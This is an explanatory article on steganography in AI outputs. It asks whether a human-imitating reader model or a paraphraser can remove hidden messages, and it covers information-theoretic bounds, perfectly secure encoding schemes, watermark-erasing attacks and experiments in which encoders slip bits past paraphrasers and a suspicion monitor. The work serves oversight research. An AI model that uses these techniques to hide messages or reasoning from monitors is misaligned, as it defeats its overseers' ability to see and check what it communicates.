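# Can a reader model trained to imitate humans remove hidden messages from AI outputs?

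## Hidden channels and the proposal to filter them through a human-like reader

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking text, image or recording. For example, an AI system that looks after a company's databases might send this status report: "The migration began on Monday and is almost finished; one large file caused a short delay. Staff will check the rest tomorrow, repair any faults and notify customers." A manager who reads it learns that the work is going well. But ten of its words have an everyday synonym that would have worked equally well: began/started, almost/nearly, finished/complete, large/big, short/brief, check/verify, rest/remainder, repair/fix, faults/errors and notify/inform. If the word in each pair that comes first alphabetically stands for 0 and the other for 1, the first sentence encodes 00111, which is 7 in binary, and the second encodes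 01111, which is 15. The seventh and fifteenth letters of the alphabet are G and O, so the hidden message is "GO".

Someone who knows the rule can read the message, but the report is accurate and reads normally, so nobody else has a reason to look for one. A hidden channel is any way a text can carry information that a human reader would not recover. One proposed remedy is to train a second model to respond to text as a human would, place it between the AI system and everyone else, and pass on only its response.

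### The prisoners and their warden

Gustavus Simmons introduced the standard example of a hidden channel in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but the warden, Willie, inspects every letter between them. If he finds a secret message, he puts them both in solitary confinement. Ordinary encryption doesn't help, because a page of gibberish would give them away, so they need to hide the plan in letters about something harmless, such as the weather. According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), Simmons had a classified problem in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to work out what else the other's equipment might secretly transmit. People who need an AI system's text but do not fully trust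 the system face much the same problem.

The usual assumption is that Willie knows the prisoners' method and lacks only their key. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) divides a steganographic system into an algorithm that generates the shared key, one that embeds the message in a text, and one that extracts it. In the status report, the key is the list of word pairs and the rule for reading them.

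A passive warden reads the letters and raises the alarm if something looks wrong, while an active warden changes the letters whether or not he suspects anything. Postal censors in the twentieth century sometimes did the latter. Anderson and Petitcolas describe one who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The original word evidently carried a hidden meaning, which the censor had removed without knowing what it was.

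Language models have made the passive warden's job much harder. A hidden message is statistically undetectable if texts with a message follow exactly the same probability distribution as texts without one, a criterion that the cryptographer Christian Cachin worked out in the 1990s. Nobody can meet it for human writing, because nobody has the exact distribution. A language model provides one, because it computes the probabilities from which it samples text. Scientific American's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* recounts how Samuel Sokota, Christian Schroeder de Witt and their colleagues used this fact to build schemes that are perfectly secure in Cachin's sense. Norelli (2025) described a method that hides one text inside another of the same length, whose topic and tone the user can steer. It encodes an entire article in seconds on ordinary hardware.

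These results concern only detection. Dimgba and Williams (2026) point out in *STEGOGUARD-LM* that a guarantee that nobody can spot a message does not show that the message survives rewriting. An active warden, who rewrites what the prisoners send, might therefore still remove it. His success depends on where the message is hidden. Anderson and Petitcolas argue that he can replace the prisoners' usable slack with noise, provided that he understands the communication as well as they do and that the slack separates cleanly from the content.

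Choices among synonyms can be separated fairly cleanly from a text's meaning. The status report uses a wording channel, which hides a message in choices among phrasings with the same meaning. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* calls this freedom of phrasing the "natural language null space". For example, "I'm hungry", "I could use a snack" and many other sentences convey roughly the same thing. The post also explains how a code could arise without anyone designing it. Developers let a model write out its reasoning step by step (a chain of thought), keep the chains that led to good results and train the model on those. If some quirk of phrasing happens to go along with success, the training strengthens it. Models can also learn to use such a channel when someone teaches them. In *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5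 Turbo on 2,000 examples to open its answers with an introduction that encoded the information that open reasoning would have spelled out. The model could then give the user's favourite answer reasonably accurately, while versions that answered directly or after a random introduction could not.

A meaning channel hides a message in the choice among different but equally acceptable contents. If a slow network link had also caused delays, the report could have mentioned it instead of the large file and satisfied the manager just as well. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a short story that encodes a message in the places it mentions and their order. An author can tie the plot so closely to known features of those places that a censor would have to rewrite the whole story to remove them.

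Both kinds of hidden channel appear in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of a contest for ways to make a model report what it knows. Entrants addressed the wording channel by removing everything except meaning, or by asking only questions with few possible answers. A model that could choose freely among claims no observation can settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, was harder to handle. Removing everything except meaning doesn't help in that case, because the claim itself carries the hidden information.

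The boundary between the two channels is blurry. One commenter on the chain-of-thought post objected that people don't treat the hunger sentences as equivalent, because they pick up mood and character from phrasing. A warden who removes all differences in phrasing also removes information that ordinary readers use.

### What the proposal consists of

The human-like reader is an active warden that does more than reword. It works in four steps:

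1. The sender, meaning the AI system whose output may carry a hidden message, writes its text.
2. The reader model takes in that text and writes the response a human would give: a summary, an answer, a decision, a follow-up question.
3. The surrounding system withholds the original text from everyone downstream.
4. The response alone goes on to the person or model that needs it.

The reader model might respond to the status report with "Good. Tell me tomorrow whether the check turned up anything." If it behaves as most managers would, it would have written the same reply had the report said the migration "started" on Monday. The reply then does not vary with the ten word choices, so the receiver, whoever is trying to recover the hidden message, cannot get GO from it.

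The filter works only if the receiver cannot see the original report. A receiver who has the report can apply the word list to it directly, whatever the reader model writes. The same is true if the response quotes the report at length, or if the receiver can open a log file that contains a copy. Without the original, the receiver can learn from the report only what affects the response, and information theory can bound how much that is.

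A significant drawback is that nobody downstream gets the AI's original text. This may be tolerable when someone needs a judgement or a short answer, but it works poorly when the text is the product. For example, an engineer who asked for a program has little use for a human's reaction to it.

### Three claims about the reader

It is easy to run together three different claims about what the reader model does with a hidden message.

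The claim about behaviour is that the reader's response does not depend on the hidden message. If "began" is changed to "started" and everything else is kept the same, the response stays the same or, since these models choose words partly at random, keeps the same probabilities. This requires more than the reader failing to understand the code. A reader that tended to answer "Good" to reports with "began" and "Great" to reports with "started" would pass on one bit of information without decoding anything. A faithful imitation of people might do this, since people also echo each other's vocabulary.

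The claim about traces, that nothing inside the reader model reveals the message, is almost certainly false for a language model. "Began" and "started" enter the model as different lists of numbers, and its later internal activity will usually differ too. Someone with access to that activity could probably train a small classifier to tell the two reports apart.

The claim about ability is that nobody could train or prompt the reader model to decode the message. That is hard to believe for a capable model, which would very likely decode the message as GO if its instructions included the ten word pairs and the rule.

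The proposal needs only the claim about behaviour, as long as nobody downstream sees the reader's internal state. That condition rules out passing on the reader's stored activations, its private reasoning or the probabilities it gave to words it did not choose. It also rules out passing on the output of tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, such as natural language autoencoders.

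*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) offers a precise way to measure the difference. Encrypting a text need not destroy any information in the mathematical sense, but a reader without the key can't use it. The paper therefore measures usable information, which is how much a text improves the decisions of a given class of readers on a given task. It compares a Receiver, who knows the code, with a Sentinel, who has similar abilities but doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is the Receiver's gain minus the Sentinel's gain. If a text raises the Receiver's accuracy from 50% to 80% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 20 percentage points, or two thirds of the Receiver's gain.

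To test the proposal this way, one would give the Receiver and the Sentinel the reader model's response instead of the original text. If the reader works, the gap should fall to about zero, even though the reader's own activations still distinguish every synonym. But that result would hold only for the chosen task and Sentinel. A Receiver might be able to use the same response for a purpose that nobody measured.

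### Training a model to respond as people do

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To train a model to respond like a human, developers collect texts paired with the replies that people wrote to them. For each token of a human reply, the training program computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token. Measured in bits, the penalty is 1 if that probability was 1/2, and 2 if it was 1/4. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over many examples. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* describes the same method used for another purpose, in which people complete 1% of a large set of tasks, the model learns to imitate their work, and the model then does the remaining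 99%.

The hope is that the model will learn to ignore hidden messages as a side effect of imitating people, since this procedure does not address them directly. If the people who wrote the replies took no notice of whether a text said "began" or "started", a model whose replies depend on the difference gains nothing and on average has a slightly higher loss. But this penalty applies only to texts in the collection, and a sender may write texts quite unlike them. It also applies only to the replies, so training puts no particular pressure on the model to discard the distinction internally.

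A paraphraser rewrites a text in new words while trying to keep the meaning. This would break the synonym code in the status report but preserve the mention of the large file and anything encoded by that mention. By contrast, the human-like reader keeps only what a person would have put into a reply, which may be much less. The untested design in *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages* resembles the paraphraser. Its "Synonymizer" converts a model's notes into other notes with the same human meaning and shuts down any attempt it detects to hide information.

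A monitor that only flags text is a passive warden, and everything it misses goes through unchanged. To measure how much this matters, Dimgba and Williams had two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, write 160 answers on conversational and technical topics. They hid messages in the answers by several methods and checked, before applying any defence, that the receiver could decode each message exactly. Their main comparison used the 104 answers that could carry every type of message. A model prompted to rewrite every text prevented full recovery of 103 of the 104 messages hidden using synonyms. When it rewrote only texts flagged by a detector set to limit false alarms, it prevented full recovery of just one. A more sensitive detector protected better, but the system then also altered 35 of 104 clean answers. The reader model in the proposal acts on every text, so it avoids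 this failure. Even when rewriting prevented full recovery, the receiver may still have recovered part of a message.

### The experiments that stand in for a direct test

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an end-to-end test of a human-imitating reader. Such a test would train a model on human responses, place it between a sender and a receiver, and count the hidden bits that reach the receiver. The experiment by Dimgba and Williams comes closest because it follows each message from sender to receiver, but it used a rewriter rather than a human-imitating reader.

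Roger and Greenblatt also tested paraphrasers by deliberately encoding information and measuring how much a decoder could still extract after the paraphrase. Such experiments are relevant to the wording channel, but much less so to the meaning channel. Using paraphrase as a detector also fails when a code survives it, because the receiver then does just as well as before and the test finds nothing. Anwar and colleagues give this as one reason to compare two readers of the same text instead.

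*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) compared human listeners with a machine listener. One model described an image, and a listener had to pick out the image from the description. The descriptions were accurate and in fluent human language, but a listener model trained jointly with the speaker still succeeded significantly more often than a human listener did. The speaker's choices must therefore have carried information that the listener model had learned to use during joint training and that the human could not use. A reader model that imitated the human listener closely enough would also have lost that information, as the proposal requires.

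## How much hidden information can pass through a reader in theory

The amount of hidden information that passes through a reader depends on how many different texts the sender could have written and how many of the differences between them change the reader's response. Information theory measures both in bits, and a few of its basic results set upper limits on the amount that can pass through.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

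The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is. It is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the value x and the sum runs over all values of X. If the AI system in the status-report example writes "began" half the time and "started" the other half, the choice has an entropy of 1 bit. If it writes "began" three times out of four, the entropy falls to 0.81 bits, because the word is easier to guess.

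The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B. The mutual information I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) is the average amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information between its input and output, over all the ways the sender could choose the inputs.

For example, suppose a paraphraser leaves "began" or "started" unchanged half the time, and otherwise picks one of the two with equal probability. The receiver then sees the wrong word a quarter of the time, so the capacity is 0.19 bits per word. No single word is reliable, but a sender who spreads a message over many words with an error-correcting code can still get about 19 bits through for every 100 words.

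### What the reader cannot add

Let M be the hidden message, X the text and R the reader's response. In the proposal M affects X, and X affects R, and there is no other route from M to R. The information that X and R together give about M splits up in two ways:

I(M;X,R) = I(M;X) + I(M;R|X) = I(M;R) + I(M;X|R)

The term I(M;R|X) is what the response reveals about the message to someone who already has the text. It is zero, because the reader had nothing but the text to go on. So I(M;X) = I(M;R) + I(M;X|R), and since mutual information is never negative,

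I(M;R) ≤ I(M;X).

The data processing inequality guarantees that the reader can't add information about the hidden message, but it doesn't guarantee that the reader removes any. A reader that copied the text exactly would pass on the whole message.

If the sender and receiver share a secret key and the sender encrypts M before hiding it, a person without the key may learn nothing from the text. I(M;X) is then zero, even though the receiver can read the whole message. The inequality should therefore be conditioned on the receiver's knowledge K, which includes the key: I(M;R|K) ≤ I(M;X|K). The proof is the same, and the formulas below are also conditional on K. The inequality can fail if the reader has another source of information about M, such as the database that the sender is reporting on.

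The entropy of the response, H(R), sets a second limit. Since I(M;R) = H(R) − H(R|M), the response cannot carry more than H(R) bits about the message, and H(R) is at most log₂ of the number of possible responses. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among eight options carries at most 3. A free reply of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could in principle carry 312 bits, although nearly all of those sequences are gibberish that an imitator of humans would not write.

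A sender may be able to pass more hidden information through the reader than the value of H(R) measured in ordinary use. If the reader approves 99% of ordinary reports, the entropy of its answer is only 0.08 bits. But a sender willing to write bad reports can make the reader refuse half of them, and then each answer carries a full bit. The 0.08-bit limit holds only if the sender has to maintain the usual approval rate to avoid suspicion.

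### Separating meaning from wording

Let S be the meaning of the text. If every text has exactly one meaning, then

H(X) = H(S) + H(X|S).

The first term is the entropy of the meaning, and the second is the entropy of the wording once the meaning is known. The equation holds because the text determines its meaning, so the uncertainty about the text and meaning together equals the uncertainty about the text alone.

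An ideal reader is one whose response R depends only on S. The data processing inequality then gives I(M;R) ≤ I(M;S) ≤ H(S). The reader removes any information carried by the variation in X that remains once S is fixed, measured by H(X|S), whatever encoding the sender used. The hidden information that gets through is at most the smaller of H(S) and H(R).

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (Huo and Xiang, 2026) builds a full theory of hiding on this kind of split. It sorts texts into non-overlapping classes of synonyms, one for each meaning. The hider picks a class, a fixed random process picks a text within it, an attacker alters the text, and the receiver looks only at the class of the altered text. Huo and Xiang prove that if the model allows no extra tolerance for changes in meaning, merging synonyms never raises the capacity above its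 value in the ordinary theory, which treats every text as distinct. This holds even though hiding at the level of meaning ignores changes of wording. If the model does allow extra tolerance, their bounds don't settle which capacity is larger.

### The ideal-paraphraser theorem

In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) prove the corresponding result for paraphrasers. In their setup, AI agents hide messages in their communications, and a monitor intercepts each text and sends on a paraphrase.

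In this model, an agent with context x writes in two steps. It picks a fact at random from a distribution h(x), then picks a wording for that fact. An ideal paraphraser keeps the fact and replaces the wording. The theorem is that the remaining hidden channel has a capacity of at most H(h(x)), the entropy of the fact. The proof uses the definition of capacity as the maximum mutual information between the text the agent sends and the text that arrives. Because the paraphraser picks the new wording without regard to the old one, the two texts are linked only through the fact, so their mutual information can't exceed the fact's entropy.

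The theorem assumes that the paraphraser identifies the fact correctly and that nothing about the old wording influences the new wording. A real paraphraser breaks the second assumption whenever it keeps a word because the original used it. The bound also compares capacity, which lets the sender choose facts in any proportion, with H(h(x)), which depends on how often the model normally chooses each fact. If a model normally gives a large file as the explanation three times out of four and a slow network link otherwise, H(h(x)) is 0.81 bits, but a sender who deliberately uses the two explanations equally often can send 1 bit. So the theorem holds for a sender who keeps to the model's normal proportions. For any other sender, the safe upper bound is log₂ of the number of acceptable facts.

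Motwani and colleagues argue that real senders will never quite reach the bound, partly because language is ambiguous. "She has wings" may describe a bird or be a metaphor, so the paraphraser and the receiver can both get the fact wrong. Accounting for ambiguity means subtracting H(S|X), the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after reading, from the right-hand side of the entropy split. They still conclude that paraphrasing is an insufficient defence.

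Motwani and colleagues point out that to change the meaning as well, the monitor would often need information it doesn't have. For example, an agent may report its tasks in an order that depends on events the monitor cannot observe. The monitor then can't tell whether the order is necessary or a code, and changing it may spoil the work.

A human-like reader avoids this difficulty, because it doesn't have to preserve the facts.

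### A report with 46 bits to spare

Suppose a longer status report has 40 places where the system can use either of two synonyms. It also has three places where the system can choose among four contents, all of them true and acceptable to the manager. It can mention any of four causes of delay, name any of four finished jobs as an example, and pick any of four remaining jobs to describe. If the sender makes every choice independently and with equal probabilities, then

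- the wording has an entropy of 40 × log₂ 2 = 40 bits,
- the meaning has an entropy of 3 × log₂ 4 = 6 bits, and
- the whole text has an entropy of 46 bits.

At five bits per letter, as in the code that spelled GO, the wording has room for eight letters. The meaning has room for one, with a bit left over. The ideal reader removes the 40 bits and may pass all 6. Whether it does depends on its responses:

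| What happens to the report | Most that can survive from the wording | Most that can survive from the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver gets it unchanged | 40 bits | 6 bits |
| A paraphraser re-tosses half of the synonym choices | about 7.5 bits | 6 bits |
| An ideal paraphraser rewrites it | 0 | 6 bits |
| An ideal reader gives one of four replies | 0 | 2 bits |
| An ideal reader answers yes or no | 0 | 1 bit |
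| An ideal reader gives all 64 versions the same reply | 0 | 0 |

The second row uses the paraphraser from the capacity example. It leaves only a fifth of a bit of hidden information in each word, but over 40 words this adds up to more than the total capacity of the meaning channel. An ideal reader would therefore remove much more hidden information than a fairly good one. Experiments are needed to measure how close real paraphrasers come to the ideal.

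The 6-bit figure also depends on the facts. If only one thing delayed the migration, an honest system can name only that cause, so that part of the report carries no hidden information. A system willing to lie about matters the manager can't check can choose from many more claims.

### Small leaks over many answers

A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit, so a reader that answers 1,000 such questions can pass on up to 1,000 bits. That is enough for 200 letters at five bits each, or nearly four 256-bit encryption keys. The limit holds even if each question depends on the earlier answers, because each new answer still adds at most one bit. If the reader can also decline to answer, each question has three possible outcomes and the limit rises to about 1.58 bits per question.

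Slight biases add up in the same way. A reader might be meant to ignore the difference between "began" and "started" but say yes 55% of the time after one and 45% after the other. This leaks up to 0.007 bits per answer. Nobody would notice it in a few dozen trials, yet 1,000 answers could carry about 7 bits, which is more than the meaning of a whole report carries in the example above.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the secret. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) studies a very large one, the parameters of a language model, which an attacker who controls the server could send out hidden in the model's ordinary answers. If the reader passes one bit per answer, sending out a one-terabyte model would take eight trillion answers.

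Their own defence uses a separate server instead of a reader. The server repeats the computation with the same random seed and checks that each token is one the honest model would plausibly have produced. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, this cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of the original amount. By their estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They note that a leak this slow may be harmless, since the model could be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it. A slow leak could still do harm if the secret is an encryption key, which fits into 256 one-bit answers and may still be valuable a year later.

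### Undetectable messages can be easy to destroy

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measures how far a method of hiding messages is from being undetectable. The measure is the relative entropy D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ (C(x)/S(x)), where C is the distribution of innocent texts and S is the distribution of texts with a hidden message (S here does not refer to the meaning of a text). A system is perfectly secure if the relative entropy is zero, and ε-secure if it is at most ε.

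If the warden never accuses an innocent prisoner, he misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^−ε, which is at least half the time at ε = 1 and every time at ε = 0. The definition covers only passive wardens, and Cachin warns that even against them the guarantee is only as good as the model of innocent text. For example, if innocent letters were random bits, an encrypted letter would be perfectly secure, "but no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption".

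*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* presents the schemes by Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and their colleagues. It shows that a method of hiding messages is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, a joint distribution of message and text that leaves the distribution of each unchanged.

Suppose the model would write "began" with probability 3/4 and "started" with probability 1/4, and the sender wants to hide one encrypted bit, which looks like a fair coin toss. If the bit is 0, the sender writes "began". If it is 1, the sender tosses a coin to choose between the two words. Overall, "began" still appears three times in four, so the warden has nothing to detect, but the receiver learns about 0.31 bits on average from the word. Many couplings of the hidden bit M and the word X would preserve these frequencies. Since I(M;X) = H(M) + H(X) − H(M,X), and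 H(M) and H(X) are the same for every coupling, the one with the lowest joint entropy H(M,X) conveys the most information.

A sender can avoid detection without giving up much capacity. According to *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008), a perfectly secure system without noise can carry up to the full entropy of its source, which would be all 46 bits of the example report. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the coupling method, a practical scheme, gets some bits wrong and is slow when it has to handle a model's whole vocabulary. The sender faces these problems even when nobody interferes with the message.

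In *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, Zamir (2024) hid the initials "OZ", encoded in 10 bits, in an email that Llama 2 wrote to ask a professor for an easier exam. A language model normally picks each token by comparing its probabilities with a random number. Zamir's scheme instead computes that number from a secret key and the next piece of the message, and without the key the result is indistinguishable from a random number. The receiver uses the key to compute the numbers for each possible piece and checks which ones best fit the tokens. If someone rewrites the email, its tokens no longer fit the numbers. Zamir acknowledges that the scheme is not very robust to edits and that a complete rephrasing should remove the message.

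Senders can give a hidden message some protection against changes to the text by hiding fewer bits. Rinberg and colleagues compare watermarks with schemes that assume the text will arrive unchanged, which can hide nearly as many bits as the response has entropy. A watermark is a statistical signal that lets someone with the right key recognise a model's output later. Designers usually want watermarks to survive editing, and even the densest watermarks of this kind carry only about one bit per block of text, which has very roughly 128 bits of entropy.

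Some undetectable messages can survive changes to the text that carries them. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* studies how much information a perfectly undetectable sender can get past an active warden, and identifies cases in which the requirement of undetectability doesn't reduce that amount. Motwani and colleagues cite work by Baranchuk that adds error correction to perfectly secure schemes so that messages survive simple paraphrasing. A reader that responds only to meaning would still remove any of these messages that are encoded in the wording.

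### Can repeated editing erase everything?

The results so far don't rule out messages hidden in a text's meaning. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem relevant to this channel, because its attack on watermarks can change what a text means.

They start from the observation that a person who wants to get rid of a watermark does not need the same essay in other words. Another essay that would get the same grade is just as good. The attacker needs two tools. One is a quality oracle, which scores any response to the prompt. The other is a perturbation oracle, which makes a small random change, such as replacing a few words, and at least sometimes preserves the quality. The attack then goes as follows:

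1. Start from the watermarked text and note its quality.
2. Make a random change.
3. Keep the new version if it is at least as good, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
4. Repeat many times.

This is a random walk among good responses. If the walk can get from any good response to any other and doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period, then after enough steps the distribution of its position is close to one that doesn't depend on where it started. The number of steps this takes is the mixing time. Because the attacker's tools don't depend on the secret key, the text after that many steps is practically independent of the key, and the detector flags it no more often than unrelated text.

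In the simple version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with probability of about (1 − f)/2, where f is the detector's false-positive rate. If f is 10%, the attack succeeds about 45% of the time. The one half arises because this version assumes good mixing only among texts of at least median quality. If the assumption also covers lower-quality texts, the probability approaches 1 − f, the highest any attacker could achieve. The number of changes needed is proportional to the mixing time divided by the probability that a change preserves quality.

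If these assumptions held for the status report, the walk would erase the 6 bits of meaning along with the 40 bits of wording, because it would end on a random choice among the 64 acceptable contents. But the quality oracle would have to distinguish true contents from false ones, because an editor that replaces the large file with a slow network link ruins the report if the network was fine.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three watermarks in Llama 2 7B's continuations of news articles. A much weaker model, T5-XL, filled in short gaps, while a reward model and GPT-3.5 checked the quality. The average detection scores, measured in standard deviations above the expected score for unmarked text, fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7, all below the usual threshold of 1.645. GPT-4 rated the edited texts only slightly worse. T5's weakness matters because an attacker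 with a model as good as the one that wrote the watermarked text could discard that text and write a new one. Likewise, a warden with a trusted model that could write the report wouldn't need the untrusted system's version.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the two main assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* and found evidence against both. To check whether the walk mixed, they took two responses to the same prompt, edited one up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama 3.1 70B was right in all but 53 of 4,555 tests, and stronger models got the remaining 53 right.

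The quality oracle was checked against human judgements of 795 edits. The best automatic judge reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 77%. Edits guided by an automatic judge removed the watermark in 26% of cases on average, but only about 10% once human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse. The rates varied a lot, and rewriting single sentences removed one of the three watermarks 75% of the time, or 49% after the human review.

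They also doubt that the walk can always get from one good response to another. If one good answer to a request for a story is *Star Wars* and another is *The Lord of the Rings*, most stories halfway between them will be a muddle, and a strict quality check would reject them. The good responses may therefore form separate groups, and a walk that starts in one group would never reach the others.

These tests don't refute the theorem, because it applies only when its conditions hold. The origin test is the more worrying result for hidden channels. If a sender can choose between two stories and a receiver can tell which one an edited text came from, the sender can transmit one bit. This was still possible after hundreds of edits, which removed some watermarks but not the plot.

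The judges in these experiments were models from 2024 and early 2025, and better ones would let an attacker make bolder changes without spoiling the text. Zhang and colleagues expected progress to favour the attacker, and they describe a thought experiment in which the attacker doesn't need to edit the text. If a prompt has N good responses, the user adds a random condition that on average only one of them meets. The model then has no choice of responses left to hide a message in. In the status report example, the manager would pick one of the 64 possible contents at random and ask for it. But the manager would first need a list of the 64, and the sender may be the only one who knows what happened to the database.

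## What paraphrasing removes in experiments

Paraphrasers are the closest thing to the human-like reader that researchers have tested. But they are meant to keep everything the sender said, including details that a manager's reply would probably leave out, such as the large file in the status report.

A paraphraser will therefore tend to let more of the meaning through than a reader model. Either could let through more of the wording, since developers instruct a paraphraser to change the words, while a model that imitates people may repeat them. So experiments on paraphrasers show how hard it is to break codes hidden in word choice, but they don't set a limit on what a reader model would leak.

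### The encode, paraphrase, decode test

In the founding study, *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt wanted to know how well a defence would hold up against models better at hiding messages than those of 2023. They had no such models, so they wrote the strongest hiding schemes they could, as programs that could call language models. If a future model can't do better than these schemes, the amount of hidden information they get past the paraphraser is an upper limit for that model.

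Each trial had four steps:

1. An encoder receives a question and a random string of bits, and writes an answer that hides the bits.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder, which knows the encoder's scheme, tries to recover the bits from the rewritten answer.
4. GPT-4 compares the answers from before and after the rewrite with a reference answer. The share of comparisons that an answer wins is its quality score.

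Without the last step, the encoder could win just by printing the bits at the end of its answer, and the paraphraser could win just by returning no text.

The questions came from two collections. AlpacaEval contains general instructions, many of them open-ended, and Roger and Greenblatt used 256 of these. AQUA-RAT contains maths problems, of which they used 254. For the maths problems they judged only the written reasoning and ignored whether the final answer was correct. They tried six schemes:

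| Scheme | Where the message goes | Length of message |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle-shifting watermark | The message determines which tokens the model favours | Varied |
| Balanced marking | The same, but with groups of tokens that have similar total probabilities | Varied |
| Introductions | The answer opens with one of 16 sentences | 4 bits |
| Ages | The answer opens with the chatbot's "age", from 0 to 63 | 6 bits |
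| Acronyms | The model hides six characters wherever it chooses, usually in an invented name or acronym | 30 bits |
| Scratchpads | The model first thinks up a hiding scheme for the question, and the decoder tries to think up the same one | 30 bits |

The two watermarks require access to token probabilities, so Llama 2 7B wrote the watermarked answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 wrote the others. The paraphraser was always GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was weaker than the encoder in most experiments. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a weaker paraphraser because a trustworthy one has to be too weak to read a hidden message and carry it into the new text.

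### What made the paraphraser work

Roger and Greenblatt wrote two prompts for the paraphraser. In the plain prompt, they asked it to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information. In the context-aware prompt, they also included the original question and asked the paraphraser to keep only what was relevant to answering it.

Giving the paraphraser the question helped substantially, especially against the scheme that hides bits in ages. With the plain prompt, the paraphraser has to keep the statement that a chatbot is 37 years old, including the six bits hidden in the number. A paraphraser that knows the question can drop the statement because the chatbot's age isn't part of the answer. This is encouraging for the human-like reader, which would also discard details the asker doesn't care about.

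Before any defence, some schemes hid several bits in each answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost always fewer than 2 bits per answer survived. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the maths problems averaged about 750 bytes, so this matches the study's main result of at most about 3 bits per kilobyte. Only the acronym and scratchpad schemes got more than 1 bit per answer through, and they lowered quality the most. For comparison, Llama 2's answers to the same problems had an average entropy of 521 bits. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a sender would need about 85 kilobytes of text, or very roughly 14,000 words, to leak a 256-bit encryption key.

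The headline result also relied on a penalty for answers that looked odd. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how suspicious each answer looked on a scale from 0 to 1, and answers rated above 0.5 lost marks. This penalty was necessary because a hidden message can survive paraphrasing if the decoder detects it and the paraphraser doesn't. Suppose each detects a hidden string of n bits with probability q, independently of the other. Then about nq(1 − q) bits get through on average. With 30 bits and q = 1/2, that is 7.5 bits per answer, and a longer string would carry more.

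The encoder could avoid the penalty by checking its own answers with the same evaluator and replacing the suspicious ones with ordinary answers that contained no message. This version of the acronym scheme lost only a little quality, and an average of 2 bits still survived paraphrasing.

In two of its successes, the encoder gave one user the password "6JUSHQ" and set another user's story about a girl and a bird in a town called NNOLMH. The paraphraser reworded everything around these strings but copied them letter for letter. A human-like reader might do better with the story, since someone retelling it could easily leave out the town's name. It would do no better with the password, because a password is useless unless the reader copies it exactly.

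Paraphrasing lowered the quality score of answers with no hidden message by 8% on the general instructions. On the maths problems, the loss was very small compared with the quality gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Roger and Greenblatt also checked whether the context-aware paraphraser was just answering the maths problems itself. They compared it with several ways of discarding GPT-4's reasoning, such as keeping only GPT-4's final answer and having GPT-3.5 Turbo write new reasoning for it. The paraphrases beat all of these and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage. So at least for maths explanations, most of what made the stronger model's text better was in its meaning, which a weaker model could preserve. Roger and Greenblatt expect this to fail for poetry and other texts where the exact wording matters.

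### How the bits were estimated

The bit counts are estimates. What Roger and Greenblatt measured was f, the fraction of messages that the decoder recovered without a single error. They estimated the capacity from it using the formula

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)),

where n is the length of the message in bits. The message is random, so the receiver starts with n bits of uncertainty. The other two terms subtract the uncertainty that remains after decoding. They assume that the decoded message is right with probability f, and that if it is wrong, the true message is equally likely to be any of the other 2ⁿ − 1 strings.

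Suppose n = 8 and f = 0.5. The two terms to subtract are 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 and 0.5 × log₂(255/0.5) ≈ 4.5, which leaves a capacity of about 3.0 bits. The decoder gets all 8 bits right half of the time, but the capacity is less than 4 bits because the receiver can't tell which messages were decoded correctly.

The formula can understate the capacity because it doesn't count partial recovery. Suppose a decoder always gets seven of the eight bits right, and the wrong bit is equally likely to be in any position. It never recovers a whole message, so f = 0 and the formula gives 0.006 bits. But the receiver has narrowed the message down from 256 strings to eight, and so has gained 5 bits of information.

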